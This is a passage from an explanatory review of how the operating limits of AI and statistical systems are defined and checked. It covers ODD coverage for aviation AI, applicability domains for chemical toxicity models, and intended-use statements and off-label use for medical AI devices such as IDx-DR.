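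How much of this EASA expects is open to interpretation. The August 2026 paper by Stefani and colleagues describes LM-16 as anticipating pairwise coverage, in which every pair of bins from two different parameters occurs together in at least one test. Ten parameters with five bins each form 45 pairs of parameters, and each pair has 25 bin combinations. That makes only 1,125 combinations to cover, and each test covers 45 of them. But pairwise testing can miss a fault that occurs only when three conditions are present at once, such as rain, a lane change and a dirty camera in Koopman and Fratrik's example.

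In April the same team had taken the stricter reading. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, require at least one test in every relevant combination and try to reduce how many combinations are relevant. They first group similar parameters. Merging the type and intensity of precipitation into one parameter with five bins reduces the ten-parameter example to 1,953,125 combinations. Engineers must then check that the merger hasn't hidden a difference that affects safety.

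Engineers next find out which parameters depend on one another. If physics fixes the relation, they can write an exact constraint and delete the combinations that can't occur or can't matter. But if they can only estimate the relation from data, they learn that some combinations are rare, and they can't delete those when the rule requires every combination, unless the certification authority agrees to relax it. Finally, they choose bin widths according to criticality, with narrow bins where a small change has a large effect on safety.

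The team applied the method to a vertical collision-avoidance system with five variables. They divided the difference in height into 100 bins of 30 feet, slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320, and each aircraft's vertical speed into 32 bins. They used 60 bins for the seconds until the aircraft are closest and nine values for the system's previous advice. The test data were 1.97 million rows from earlier simulations.

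| Stage | Combinations | Covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five variables | 55,296,000 | – | – |
| Previous advice and the other aircraft's vertical speed reduced to one bin each | 192,000 | 6,455 | 3.36% |
| Physical constraints applied | 76,416 | 2,001 | 2.62% |

The first constraint concerns aircraft that are too far apart in height to collide in the time left. With τ seconds to go, a conflict is possible only if the difference in height is no more than

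h = min(1,500, 100 + 3,200 τ / 60) feet.

Here 1,500 feet is the limit of the ODD, 100 feet is the separation that counts as a near collision, and 3,200 feet a minute is the fastest the aircraft can climb or descend. At ten seconds the bound is about 630 feet. Beyond 26 seconds the bound has no effect, because an aircraft can cross the whole range in that time. The second constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically.

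Coverage fell after the constraints were applied because they deleted more than two-thirds of the combinations that the old simulations had reached. Low figures were to be expected, since nobody had designed those simulations to cover the ODD. The list of over 74,000 empty combinations is more useful than the figures because engineers can turn it into new tests.

Most of the reduction came from collapsing two variables before applying any constraint, which cut the space by 99.7 percent. The team could collapse one of them, the other aircraft's vertical speed, because that aircraft flew level in all their scenarios. A real aircraft may climb or descend, and the ODD allows it to do so at up to 3,200 feet a minute, so covering all 76,416 combinations would still leave most of the ODD untested.

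The second constraint is also questionable. Two aircraft that are moving apart are safe if the system gives no instruction, but a wrong instruction to climb could bring them back together, and a test that skips these encounters would miss that error. The first constraint doesn't have this problem, since it allows for the fastest possible change of height.

The case study didn't use the whole method either. With only five variables, the team didn't need to group them, and they treated every part of each range as equally critical. They present the study as a proof of concept and acknowledge that coverage is necessary but not sufficient for safety. A combination counts as covered once one test falls in it, even if the system gave bad advice.

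Covering every combination also says nothing about whether the data have the right proportions, which is what DM-07 asks. In their August paper Stefani and colleagues compare the observed share Q of data in each bin with the prescribed share P, using a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P log(P / Q).

D is zero when the data match the distribution the ODD prescribes. If the ODD prescribes an even split between two bins and the data fall 90 to 10, D is about 0.51 with natural logarithms. The researchers suggest treating a D of 0.5 or more as a failure and a D below 0.05 as excellent, though these thresholds are their own, not EASA's. They had also tried the chi-squared test, which EASA names as an option, and found it unsuitable for large data sets. For a given mismatch in proportions, its result grows with the number of samples, so a trivial difference can fail the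 test if there are enough data.

The paper tells engineers to take the prescribed shares from real-world data if such data exist, then from simulations, and only after that from statistical assumptions or expert judgement.

### Limits fitted to data

If data can supply the distributions, perhaps they can supply the ranges too. Werner and colleagues found it unclear whether EASA would permit this and assumed it would not. In January 2026, another DLR team with several of the same members proposed a way to derive the ranges from data in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026). The method is meant for complex systems whose conditions experts can't fully write down, especially where parameters interact.

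Their method places a smooth bump, highest at the centre and fading with distance, on each recorded data point that belongs in the ODD. If αᵢ(x) is the height of bump i at a new condition x, the combined score is

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) (1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − α_N(x)).

Two bumps of height 0.5 thus give a score of 0.75. A condition counts as inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. The developers set this threshold using held-back data, so that only a chosen share of valid conditions, say 10 percent, falls outside. If they also have examples of conditions that don't belong in the ODD, the program shrinks the nearest bumps until those examples score low enough.

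This follows the shape of the data much more closely than the tightest convex boundary around all the points does. In one test, the researchers removed a region from the vertical collision-avoidance data and measured how often each method wrongly accepted points from it. The convex boundary accepted 55 percent and the bumps accepted 4 percent, which fell to about half a percent when the researchers supplied points from the region as counterexamples.

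The team also compared the fitted limits with the known ones for the two collision-avoidance networks. More than 99 percent of the conditions that the fitted ODD accepted were inside the known ODD. But at the 10 percent setting, the fitted ODD accepted only 59 percent of the test conditions inside the known ODD for vertical advice and 46 percent for horizontal advice, because much of the permitted space did not appear in the recorded flights.

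Whether that is a fault depends on what the limits are for. A region that stays close to the data is a cautious boundary for operation, and the falling score can give an early warning as conditions drift away from it. But it is seriously flawed as a requirement, because the data used to fit it will nearly always satisfy it. The April study could report 3 percent coverage only because its ranges came from outside the data. If the team had fitted the ODD to their 1.97 million rows, it would have excluded most of the empty combinations, and the same simulations would have looked close to complete.

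Christensen and colleagues also point out that conditions where the data is dense aren't necessarily safe. A fitted ODD includes an unsafe condition if it occurs often in the records and excludes a safe one that never occurs. They offer their method as a supplement to expert judgement and as one piece of evidence in a larger safety argument.

The take-off example from Kaakai and colleagues suggests a workable way to separate the model's limits from the component's. A shortage of data narrows the model's limits there too, but the aircraft's mission still sets the component's limits. Take-offs below sea level therefore stay on record as cases the developers must handle by other means or collect data for. A fitted ODD on its own would have left them out, and its readers would not know that the aircraft was supposed to make them.

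## Computing limits from training data: applicability domains in chemistry

The DLR team offered limits fitted to recorded flights as a supplement to expert judgement, but chemists have made limits fitted to data their main safeguard. They are supposed to define an applicability domain for each (quantitative) structure–activity relationship ((Q)SAR) model, which is the range of chemicals and responses for which they consider its predictions reliable. Software can then check every submitted chemical against that domain.

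The argument for computing limits is that the maker of a toxicity model can't list the molecules that users will submit, some of which nobody has yet made, whereas a carmaker can name the roads a car may use. A program can describe any molecule with the same numerical measures used for the training compounds and calculate how far it lies from them. The user doesn't have to interpret a label, and a regulator who has the training data can repeat the calculation. This kind of check also takes little effort to set up. *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026) describes an open software library with 11 methods, each of which fits a domain to the training data and then checks whether a new molecule falls inside it.

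A fitted domain made a poor requirement in aviation because the aircraft's mission determines what the component must handle. A (Q)SAR model has no such mission. If it can't handle a chemical, the user can often run a laboratory test or try another model, so the domain only has to identify the chemicals that need one of these alternatives.

### The OECD principles

In November 2004 the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly industrialised countries, agreed on five principles for validating (Q)SAR models for regulatory use. OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) explains what each one requires of a model's developers:

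1. **A defined endpoint.** They state exactly which property the model predicts and which experiments produced the data.
2. **An unambiguous algorithm.** They describe the method well enough for someone else to reproduce a prediction.
3. **A defined domain of applicability.** They state the chemical structures and responses for which the model predicts "with a given reliability", in enough detail for an assessor to determine how any given substance relates to them.
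4. **Appropriate measures of goodness-of-fit, robustness and predictivity.** They report how well the model fits its training data and how well it predicts other compounds.
5. **A mechanistic interpretation, if possible.** They explain how the model's results agree with what toxicologists know.

Regulators wanted a defined domain because companies were about to send them predictions in place of experimental results. REACH, the European Union's main law on chemicals, came into force in 2007 and encourages companies to use (Q)SAR predictions where experimental data are lacking. *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* (Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues, 2012) points out that a training set contains only certain kinds of structure. A model may still return a confident prediction for a molecule unlike any of them. *Merging Counter-Propagation and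 Back-Propagation Algorithms* (2024) quotes an older definition, which says a model should be used only "by interpolation not extrapolation".

Developers measure a model's accuracy inside the domain they have chosen, and the OECD notes that a narrower domain generally improves the measured accuracy.

The OECD doesn't prescribe how to calculate a domain, and many developers still don't define one. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models*, published in September 2025, covers models that predict whether chemicals disrupt thyroid hormones. It found no explicit domain for 32 of them, about 37 percent.

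### Drawing the boundary

The simplest method records the lowest and highest value of each descriptor in the training set. A descriptor is a number calculated from a molecule's structure, such as its weight or an estimate of how readily it dissolves in fat. A new chemical is inside the domain if

minⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ maxⱼ for every descriptor j.

With two descriptors, the domain is a rectangle. Its corners often contain no training molecules, because descriptors tend to rise and fall together. If the heavy training molecules are all fat-soluble and the light ones are not, a heavy molecule that isn't fat-soluble still falls inside the rectangle.

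Leverage takes these correlations into account. It measures how far a chemical lies from the centre of the training data, relative to the spread of the data in that direction:

h = x′(X′X)⁻¹x.

Here X is a table with one row for each training compound and one column for each descriptor, plus a column of ones. The new chemical's row in the same format is x, written as a column, and the prime mark swaps rows and columns. *Machine Learning Prediction of Transthyretin Binding for Thyroid Hormone Transport Disruption* (2026) uses the customary rule, which puts a chemical outside the domain if its leverage exceeds a warning value of

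h* = 3(p + 1) / n

for p descriptors and n training compounds. The average leverage of the training compounds is (p + 1)/n, so the warning value is three times the average.

Suppose a model has 20 training compounds and one descriptor, with a mean of 2, and the squared distances from that mean add up to 40. The warning value is 3 × 2/20 = 0.3, and the leverage formula reduces to

h = 1/20 + (x − 2)² / 40.

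A chemical with a descriptor value of 5 has a leverage of 0.05 + 9/40 = 0.275 and is inside the domain. One with a value of 6 has a leverage of 0.05 + 16/40 = 0.45 and is outside. The boundary lies at about 5.2, but this depends on the factor of three, which is a convention. *Computer-Aided Strategy on 5-(Substituted benzylidene) Thiazolidine-2,4-Diones* (2024) uses a factor of 2.5, which would lower the warning value in this example to 0.25 and exclude the chemical at 5.

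Leverage can't detect a gap in the middle of the data. The 20 compounds would have the same mean and sum of squares if ten lay at about 0.6 and ten at about 3.4. A new chemical at 2 would then have the lowest possible leverage, 0.05, even though no training compound was near it.

Nearest-neighbour methods solve this by measuring the distance to actual compounds. One version averages the distances d to the k closest training compounds,

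D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) / k,

and accepts the chemical if D is no greater than it is for, say, 95 percent of the training compounds themselves. Chemists often calculate the distance from substructures instead of descriptors. If one molecule has a substructures, another has b and they share c, their Tanimoto similarity is

T = c / (a + b − c),

and the distance is 1 − T. Two molecules with 30 and 40 substructures, 20 of them shared, have a similarity of 20/50, or 0.4.

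Density methods use all the training compounds at once. They place a bump on each compound, as the DLR team did with recorded flights, and add up the heights at the new chemical's position. With Gaussian bumps of width s, the score is proportional to

f(x) = Σ exp(−dᵢ² / 2s²),

and a chemical with too low a score is outside. This finds gaps, but the result depends on the width of the bumps and on the cut-off.

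If these methods use only the model's descriptors, they can miss differences that the descriptors don't measure. Suppose the single descriptor in the example is how readily a molecule dissolves in fat, and a new molecule has an ordinary value of 2 but carries a reactive group that none of the 20 training compounds had. Its leverage is 0.05, so it passes the leverage check. It also passes the range check, and if some training compounds have values near 2, it passes the nearest-neighbour and density checks.

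A fragment check catches this molecule by looking for pieces of its structure that occur in no training compound. *Principles and procedures for handling out-of-domain and indeterminate results* (Amberg, Andaya and colleagues, 2018) describes a drug impurity of this type. It reacts with water to form hydrazoic acid, which has shown evidence of causing mutations. A program that looks for known dangerous structures, called alerts, found none and classified the impurity as negative, but also flagged features absent from its reference compounds. A second program, based on statistics, placed the impurity out of domain. The OECD warns more generally that a program based on alerts may find no effect simply because its alerts do not include the relevant fragment.

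### From a valid model to a valid prediction

Regulators learned from using the 2004 principles that a valid model can still produce a prediction they can't accept. OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* therefore adds four principles for individual predictions: the input must be correct, the substance must be within the applicability domain, the prediction must be reliable, and the outcome must be fit for the regulatory purpose. Italy's national health institute and the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) led the expert group of more than 40 people that drew them up. According to the framework's abstract, a second edition in 2024 added a reporting format for results that combine several predictions.

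A prediction can fail on any of the four. A user may enter a salt in a different form from the one the developers used. The substance may be inside the domain but in a part with few training examples, or the body may convert it into something more dangerous that the model does not account for. Even an accurate number can be useless for the decision. In one of the OECD's examples, a model predicts a solubility of 0.09 mg per litre with high uncertainty, and the law treats substances differently above and below 0.10 mg per litre.

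An assessor rates the uncertainty of each element as low, medium or high, then reaches an overall rating, giving more weight to the critical elements. An overall rating of low or medium is generally acceptable. The Framework sets no numerical thresholds, partly because scientists haven't agreed on any.

If a substance is clearly outside the domain, the assessor should normally disregard the prediction. The Framework allows exceptions, for example when nobody can test the substance but the regulator still needs a number. It also treats the domain as provisional, since a substance may be outside only because no data on similar substances existed when the developers built the model. If later experiments show that the model predicts those similar substances well, the assessor can have more confidence in the prediction, even though the substance is still formally outside. The OECD suggests that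 a thorough check of the individual prediction may be more informative than the domain.

### Industrial chemicals under REACH

REACH makes the applicability domain a legal condition for using a (Q)SAR result. Under Annex XI, a company may use the result if the model is scientifically valid, the substance falls within the model's domain, the result is adequate for the purpose and the documentation is sufficient. ECHA's *How to use and report (Q)SARs* (2025) advises companies to address these conditions explicitly in the files they submit.

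ECHA's concept of a domain covers much more than a leverage value. *COM guidance statement (G11)* (2026), from the UK's Committee on Mutagenicity, summarises ECHA's checks, which cover the descriptors and structural fragments, the mechanism and metabolism where possible, whether the training set contains similar compounds, and how accurately the model predicts them. ECHA also asks for special care with substances such as surfactants and those with several constituents. It considers predictions outside the domain normally unreliable and hard to justify.

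Companies often submit several predictions for one property. In a webinar Q&A, ECHA said it starts with the company's overall result and then checks every prediction behind it. For example, if one of two predictions was out of domain and unreliable, the company may have based its conclusion on the other alone, but it has to explain why.

### Mutagenic impurities in medicines

Drug regulators let two computer predictions replace a laboratory test. In 2014 the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common technical standards for medicines, introduced its M7 guideline on impurities that can damage DNA. *An assessment of mutagenicity of chemical substances by (quantitative) structure–activity relationship* calls it the first international guideline to accept (Q)SAR as an alternative to biological experiments for assessing effects on human health. The impurities occur in traces,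 come in many kinds and are sometimes unstable, so chemists often can't isolate enough of one to test.

M7 requires one program based on expert rules and one based on statistics. Both predict the result of the Ames test, which detects mutations in bacteria. If both predictions are negative and the impurity is inside both domains, the company can assign it to Class 5, meaning it needs no further testing for mutagenicity.

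If an impurity is out of domain for one program, the company can't assign it to Class 5 without further assessment, according to a question-and-answer document from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *M7(R2) Assessment and Control of DNA Reactive (Mutagenic) Impurities in Pharmaceuticals* (2023). An expert may compare the impurity with similar compounds that have Ames results, examine whether its structure could react with DNA, or run another program of the same type that does cover it. The FDA adds that a mutagenic structure is unlikely to be out of domain, because chemists understand well which structures react with DNA.

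Amberg and colleagues report a large test of that claim. Drug companies ran the programs on 15,886 of their own compounds, for which they already had Ames results. Most of these compounds had not been used to build the programs.

| Statistical program | Rule-based program | Compounds | Mutagenic in the Ames test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | 7,978 | 8.1% |
| Out of domain | Negative | 2,027 | 11.8% |
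| Out of domain | Out of domain | 1,558 | 11.8% |
| Negative | Positive | 499 | 37.5% |
| Out of domain | Positive | 296 | 36.2% |
| Positive | Positive | 1,253 | 59.7% |

When the rule-based program's prediction was negative, a compound outside the statistical program's domain was more likely to be a mutagen than one inside the domain that both programs predicted to be negative, but only by about 37 in 1,000. The rule-based program's prediction made a much larger difference. The statistical program's output was still informative outside its domain. When it gave a probability of mutagenicity below 0.2, 8.8 percent of the compounds were mutagens, close to the share when both programs gave clear negatives. When it gave a probability of 0.2 to 0.4, 17.1 percent were mutagens.

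These results support the FDA's view that an out-of-domain result is not itself a sign of danger. But more than one in nine of the compounds outside both domains were mutagens, so such a result isn't reassuring either. The sample may be unrepresentative, because companies have mostly tested impurities that already had an alert.

Out-of-domain results are common. About 18 percent of impurities in new drugs approved in 2016 and 2017 had them, according to an analysis that Amberg and colleagues cite. Companies resolved 70 percent of these cases with expert knowledge and 6 percent with another model. They tested the impurity or controlled its level in 21 percent, and did nothing further in 3 percent. Controlling the level means treating the impurity as a mutagen, which for long-term medicines usually limits the daily intake to 1.5 micrograms.

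Expert review of an out-of-domain result can either clear an impurity or flag it as a possible mutagen. In one case that Amberg and colleagues describe, the statistical program didn't recognise the phosphine group in two impurities, but two close relatives containing phosphorus had tested negative, so the impurities went into Class 5. In another, the rule-based program found no alert and the statistical one placed the impurity out of domain. The reviewers found that the most similar compounds with its oxime group were mutagens, so they assigned it to Class 3, for impurities with an alert and no test data. The Committee on Mutagenicity cites a 2021 study in which expert review overturned 75 percent of out-of-domain calls.

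A company can also extend the domain by adding the drug itself, or a related compound it has tested, to the statistical program's training data. This is often enough to bring the impurity inside the domain without substantially changing the model. A measured result for a closely related compound is a good reason for more confidence, but the training data may still contain little information about the part of the impurity that differs from the drug.

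### Whether error rises outside the domain

Amberg and colleagues found only a modest difference between performance inside and outside the domain for mutagenicity, but several studies from 2026 report much larger differences for other properties. In these studies, researchers set aside compounds with known results, defined the domain from the remaining data and compared the model's performance inside and outside it. *An Explainable Machine Learning-Based QSAR Framework for Predicting Thrombin Inhibitory Activity* concerns a blood-clotting enzyme, and *ERβ-Score* concerns a target for breast cancer drugs. *Predicting Blood–Brain Barrier Permeability from Experimental Data* covers the passage of drugs into the brain, and *Odor-Sight* covers the activity of odorants.

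| Prediction | Basis of the domain | Compounds inside / outside | Performance inside | Performance outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrombin inhibition | Most similar training compound | 962 / 76 | R² 0.60 | R² about 0 |
| Oestrogen receptor β | Five most similar training compounds | 316 / 23 | AUC 0.87 | AUC 0.41 |
| Passage into the brain | Leverage and size of error | 199 / 13 | Error 0.44 log units | Error 0.96 log units |
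| Odorant activity | Unfamiliar atoms and their surroundings | 380 / 40 | 9.2% wrong | 15.0% wrong |

The thrombin and oestrogen-receptor models had no useful accuracy outside their domains, since an R² of 0 is no better than always predicting the average and an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. But the thrombin model's accuracy declined gradually, which a sharp boundary doesn't show. When the researchers divided the test compounds into quarters by similarity, R² was 0.26 in the least similar quarter and rose to 0.49, 0.73 and 0.75 in the others. The least similar quarter has about 260 compounds, so more than 180 of them must have been inside the domain.

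The other two results are less convincing. In the brain study, four of the 13 compounds outside the domain were there only because the model had made large errors on them. Excluding compounds for this reason guarantees a higher error outside the domain, and users can't do it for a new chemical whose true value is unknown. The odorant model made only six errors outside its domain, too few to establish a difference.

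*ToxLens* (2026) compares many kinds of toxicity. Average AUC rose from 0.77 for the quarter of molecules least similar to the training set to 0.86 for the most similar quarter. For one test of oestrogen receptor binding it rose from 0.71 to 0.96, but for the Ames test it varied only modestly, which is consistent with the drug companies' data. The paper warns against treating similarity as a rule for whether the prediction for an individual molecule is reliable.

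A harder test holds out molecules at the edge of the known structures. *Beyond Scaffold Splits* (2026) applied this test to models that predict how the body absorbs and processes drugs. Error rose by 118.9 percent on average, compared with 96.0 and 54.1 percent for two other ways of making a test difficult. For one property, the model did worse than chance. Distance from the training data can greatly increase error, but the effect varies by property, so a single cut-off for all models would be too strict for some and too lenient for others.

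### Disagreement about the same compound

Whether a compound falls inside a model's domain can depend more on the method used to define the domain than on the compound. Sahigara and colleagues applied ten methods to two models that predict how strongly chemicals accumulate in aquatic organisms. Both models used five descriptors and 378 training compounds. On a test set of 108 compounds from another source, the range method placed two outside the first model's domain, while the density method placed 46 outside. Five of the ten methods excluded one compound that the model predicted well, and the other five included it.

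Excluding more compounds tended to improve the results. With the density method, the first model's Q², a measure similar to R², rose from 0.62 for all 108 compounds to 0.77 for the 62 that remained. But users would get no accepted prediction for the other 43 percent.

Across the two models and two test sets, a method placed at least one compound outside its boundary in 37 comparisons. In seven of them, the average error was lower outside the boundary than inside. Three of the seven came from a distance measure proportional to leverage, although that measure excluded only five or six compounds each time.

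Changing the descriptors can affect the domain as much as changing the method. *Establishment of an Integrated Model for Predicting Compound Mutagenicity* (2025) calculated leverage for one data set with two sets of descriptors. One set placed 127 compounds outside the domain and the other placed eight, and they were not the same compounds. The final model, which combined both sets, predicted all eight correctly. In *Odor-Sight*, the drug imatinib is unlike the training compounds as a whole molecule, but it is inside the domain because those compounds contain its atoms in similar surroundings.

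Researchers don't always mean the same thing by "out-of-domain". In *Machine Learning Modeling for ABC Transporter Efflux and Inhibition* (2025), a compound is out-of-domain if the model gives it a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. This rule identifies uncertain predictions, but a molecule unlike the training data would pass if its prediction were confident.

### Intervals in place of a boundary

Some chemists want to replace the yes-or-no answer with a measure of how far off the prediction could be. In *Beyond Heuristics*, Jeliazkova, Kochev and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to more than 100 models on VEGA, a widely used (Q)SAR platform. VEGA already gives each prediction a domain score from 0 to 1, which combines similarity to the training set with other checks, but the score doesn't translate into a probability that the prediction is right.

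Their method, conformal prediction, uses compounds with known values that played no part in training the model. For each one, the researchers divide the model's actual error by the error that a second model expects for a molecule of that structure. They then find the value q that about 90 percent of these ratios don't exceed. With 99 compounds, q is the 90th smallest ratio. For a new chemical with prediction ŷ and expected error σ, the interval is

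ŷ ± qσ.

If the new chemicals come from the same population as the set-aside ones, on average at least 90 percent of such intervals will contain the true value. In practice, 88.8 percent did for compounds with low domain scores and 99.2 percent for those with high scores. Both figures include compounds from the models' training sets, which probably makes them higher than they would be for new chemicals.

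A prediction can be imprecise even when the chemical has a high domain score. The herbicide trifluralin had the maximum score of 1 in a model that predicts the highest dose with no harmful effect on the liver. The model predicted about 124 mg per kg of body weight, fairly close to the measured 154, but the prediction interval ran from about 8 to 2,000. A prediction with a score of 0 can still be useful. For 2,3,4-trichloroaniline, which had that score, a model of toxicity to fish predicted the most toxic class when the correct one was the second most toxic. The conformal method returned both classes, which is enough for a regulator to conclude that the chemical is acutely toxic.

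The researchers also ran 44 of the models on about 500,000 chemicals from an inventory kept by the US Environmental Protection Agency. Only 1.8 percent of the predictions had a high domain score, and half had a score below 0.5. A regulator who accepted only high scores would have to discard nearly all of these predictions, but with intervals could still use a rough prediction where the whole interval lies on one side of a legal threshold.

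Even with intervals, users still need to know whether a chemical resembles those already in the data. The 90 percent figure assumes that new chemicals resemble the set-aside ones, and *Beyond Scaffold Splits* points out that this assumption fails for molecules at the edge of the known structures. Jeliazkova and colleagues acknowledge that coverage can fall below the target in such cases. Even when the overall figure is correct, it is an average, so the intervals may be too wide for drug-like compounds and too narrow for environmental contaminants.

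## Stating a purpose and relying on clinicians: intended use of medical AI devices

A (Q)SAR program can compare a chemical with its training data because the user supplies the whole structure. A diagnostic program often receives only an image, and the facts that determine whether the program suits the patient, such as age and earlier diagnoses, are in the medical record or known to the patient. Makers of medical devices therefore state each device's limits in words and rely on clinicians to apply them.

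One advantage of this arrangement is that the maker can collect evidence for a single purpose from the kind of patient the device is for. Another is that clinicians already match patients to drugs and laboratory tests, and they can make allowances that a fixed boundary can't. If a device is labelled for patients aged 22 and over, a doctor can consider whether its result would still be useful for a 21-year-old. But the doctor needs to know which patients the maker tested the device on, and to be able to judge how much a new patient's differences from them matter.

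### Intended use and indications for use

US law distinguishes a device's intended use, which is its general purpose, from its indications for use, which are the disease or condition it addresses and the patients it is for. IDx-DR, for example, is a program that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. Devices of this type are intended to evaluate images of the eye and identify retinal disease. IDx-DR's indications cover only one disease in one group of adults, using photographs from one model of camera.

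The intended use largely determines how a device reaches the market. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most are in Class II, the middle of three risk classes, and came through the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. Under the legal test described in Kim's *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (2026), the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It must also have the same technological characteristics or, if they differ, be as safe and raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

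If no predicate has the same intended use, the maker of a low- or moderate-risk device can file a De Novo request. When the FDA grants one, it creates a new type of device and can set rules, called special controls, for all later devices of that type. Class III devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, counted 925 submissions through 510(k) (median review 134 days), 23 through De Novo (264 days) and four through premarket approval (349 days). The shorter 510(k) review gives makers a reason to describe a new product's purpose in the same terms as an old one's.

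The indications have more influence on what the maker must test. Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the FDA's summary of its 2018 decision to grant IDx-DR's De Novo request. The special controls require clinical data that support the indications, collected under the conditions in which people will use the device. They also require the label to warn against using the device to screen for any other disease. Innolitics records that AEYE Health's competing program, cleared through 510(k) in 2022 for the same group of patients, had its own clinical test. But it also reports that IDx-DR's maker supplied no new clinical data for a 2021 software update that kept the indications identical.

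A device's indications may differ from its predicate's if the difference doesn't create a new intended use. EyeArt, another retinal program, also detects a more severe stage of the disease and works with two Canon cameras, according to the indications in its FDA filing.

Kim objects that a purpose is a poor guide to risk. A program that analyses snoring and one that assesses strokes in their first six hours are both in Class II. The five largest categories of AI device contain nearly half of all such devices and have no special controls relevant to AI. Kim goes too far in describing 510(k) as a route without testing requirements, since the special controls for retinal programs require clinical data. However, that requirement applies to one type of device, and many AI products belong to types with no similar requirement.

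### The IDx-DR statement, clause by clause

IDx-DR was the first authorised device to give a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image, according to The Hospitalist's report on the FDA's announcement. It is meant for primary care clinics, where nobody may be qualified to check its answer against the image. Clinicians therefore mainly choose the right patients beforehand and act on the result afterwards.

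Digital Diagnostics now sells the program as LumineticsCore. The current indications, in the company's document *LumineticsCore*, differ from those of 2018 mainly by defining "adults" as people aged 22 or older.

| Clause | What it covers | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| For use by health care providers | Staff who have had training; they need no earlier experience of eye imaging | The clinic |
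| Detects more than mild diabetic retinopathy | Level 35 or higher on a standard severity scale, or diabetic swelling of the central retina | Fixed by the design |
| Adults aged 22 or older | The trial's patients were 22 to 84 | The clinician |
| Diagnosed with diabetes | The program is not a test for diabetes itself | The clinician |
| No earlier diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy | The trial enrolled only such patients | The clinician, from the record or the patient |
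| Topcon NW400 camera | Colour photographs of the retina, two for each eye | The clinic; the software checks image quality |

The age clause reflects the trial and a legal definition. Zapotoczny and colleagues explain that the FDA's device centre counts everyone under 22 as a paediatric patient, and the maker submitted no data to support use in that group. The retina does not change abruptly at 22, so a clinician could reasonably trust the program more for a 21-year-old than for a nine-year-old. Software that enforced the clause would refuse both.

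The requirement for a diabetes diagnosis matters even if the program reads every retina equally well. In the trial, which took place at ten primary care sites, 819 of the 900 patients had results that the researchers could fully analyse. Of these, 198 had the disease and IDx-DR caught 173, a sensitivity of 87.4 percent. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5 percent. Both figures beat the trial's targets of 85 and 82.5 percent. Of the program's 238 positive results, 73 percent were correct. That share is the positive predictive value, and it depends on how common the disease is:

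PPV = Se × p / (Se × p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)),

where Se is the sensitivity, Sp the specificity and p the proportion of patients who have the disease. In the trial p was about 0.24, partly because the researchers sought out patients with poorly controlled blood sugar. If p were 0.05, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 30 percent, and seven out of ten referrals would be unnecessary. A clinic that tested people without diabetes would push the figure lower still.

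Patients already diagnosed with retinopathy should be seeing an eye specialist, so a screening result would add little. Digital Diagnostics also describes the product as intended for people not currently under a specialist's care, a condition the indications omit. It warns that anyone with blurred vision should see an eye doctor right away. The device is therefore meant for fewer patients than the indications alone suggest, and a clinician has to read the warnings as well.

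The software can check very little of this. It needs only the photographs, so it can't check the patient's age or whether the patient has diabetes or an earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. It does assess the quality of the photographs, and since the 2021 update it has also checked that it has the right number for each eye. A program could check the camera requirement too, because an image file can record which model produced it, but the FDA describes only the checks on quality and number. The label tells users not to submit photographs from any other camera.

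The quality check works as a limit because the program gives no result when the photographs are inadequate. In the trial, 38 patients still had photographs of insufficient quality after staff had completed the imaging procedure, which allowed several retries and drops to widen the pupil. Ten of the 38 had the disease, about the same proportion as among the other patients. The lack of a result therefore does not indicate that a patient is free of the disease, and the label's instructions are to retest the patient at once or refer them to an eye specialist.

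### Off-label use and the doctor's judgement

American doctors may use a device outside its indications, which they call off-label use. Federal law gives the FDA authority over what makers sell and what they claim for it, but bars the agency from interfering when a practitioner uses a legally marketed device to treat a patient for some other condition. This division reflects the difference between assessing evidence about groups of patients, as the FDA's reviewers do, and treating one person, who may not resemble anyone in the trial. The states license doctors and oversee how they practise.

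Kim wants much stricter rules for medical AI but accepts that off-label use is common and often essential. Off-label use lets doctors tailor treatment to the patient, and some off-label uses have become standard care. It may also be the only way to treat some groups, particularly children, for whom ethical or practical obstacles prevent clinical testing.

Doctors can often judge an off-label use of a physical device from how the device works. Kim's example is a long, thin catheter that delivers fluids or drugs into a vein. It is approved for the deep veins of the arm, with a specified diameter and insertion technique. Doctors also insert it elsewhere, because they can compare its diameter, pressure and flow rate with what the new site requires.

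Doctors can't make such a comparison with a neural network. They can't tell from the structure of a retinal program how well it will read the eye of a ten-year-old. If its accuracy falls in a new group, the doctor can't see why and may not notice, because the program still gives one of the same two answers. Davis (2024), in *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, adds that doctors don't specialize in how AI behaves off-label. They may therefore be unable to make a fully informed decision, however well they know the patient.

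Some off-label use may develop without anyone deciding on it. Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke notifies a doctor when a scan shows signs of a stroke, so that the doctor looks at it first, but it is not supposed to make the diagnosis. Because the program has to recognise a stroke to send a notification, Kim suggests that doctors who find the notifications usually correct may start to treat them as diagnoses. They might then also take the absence of a notification as a sign that the patient is well. Kim raises this only as a possibility, but cites research that gives some support to the general worry. In that research, AI recommendations reinforced clinicians' correct decisions but reinforced their mistakes much more.

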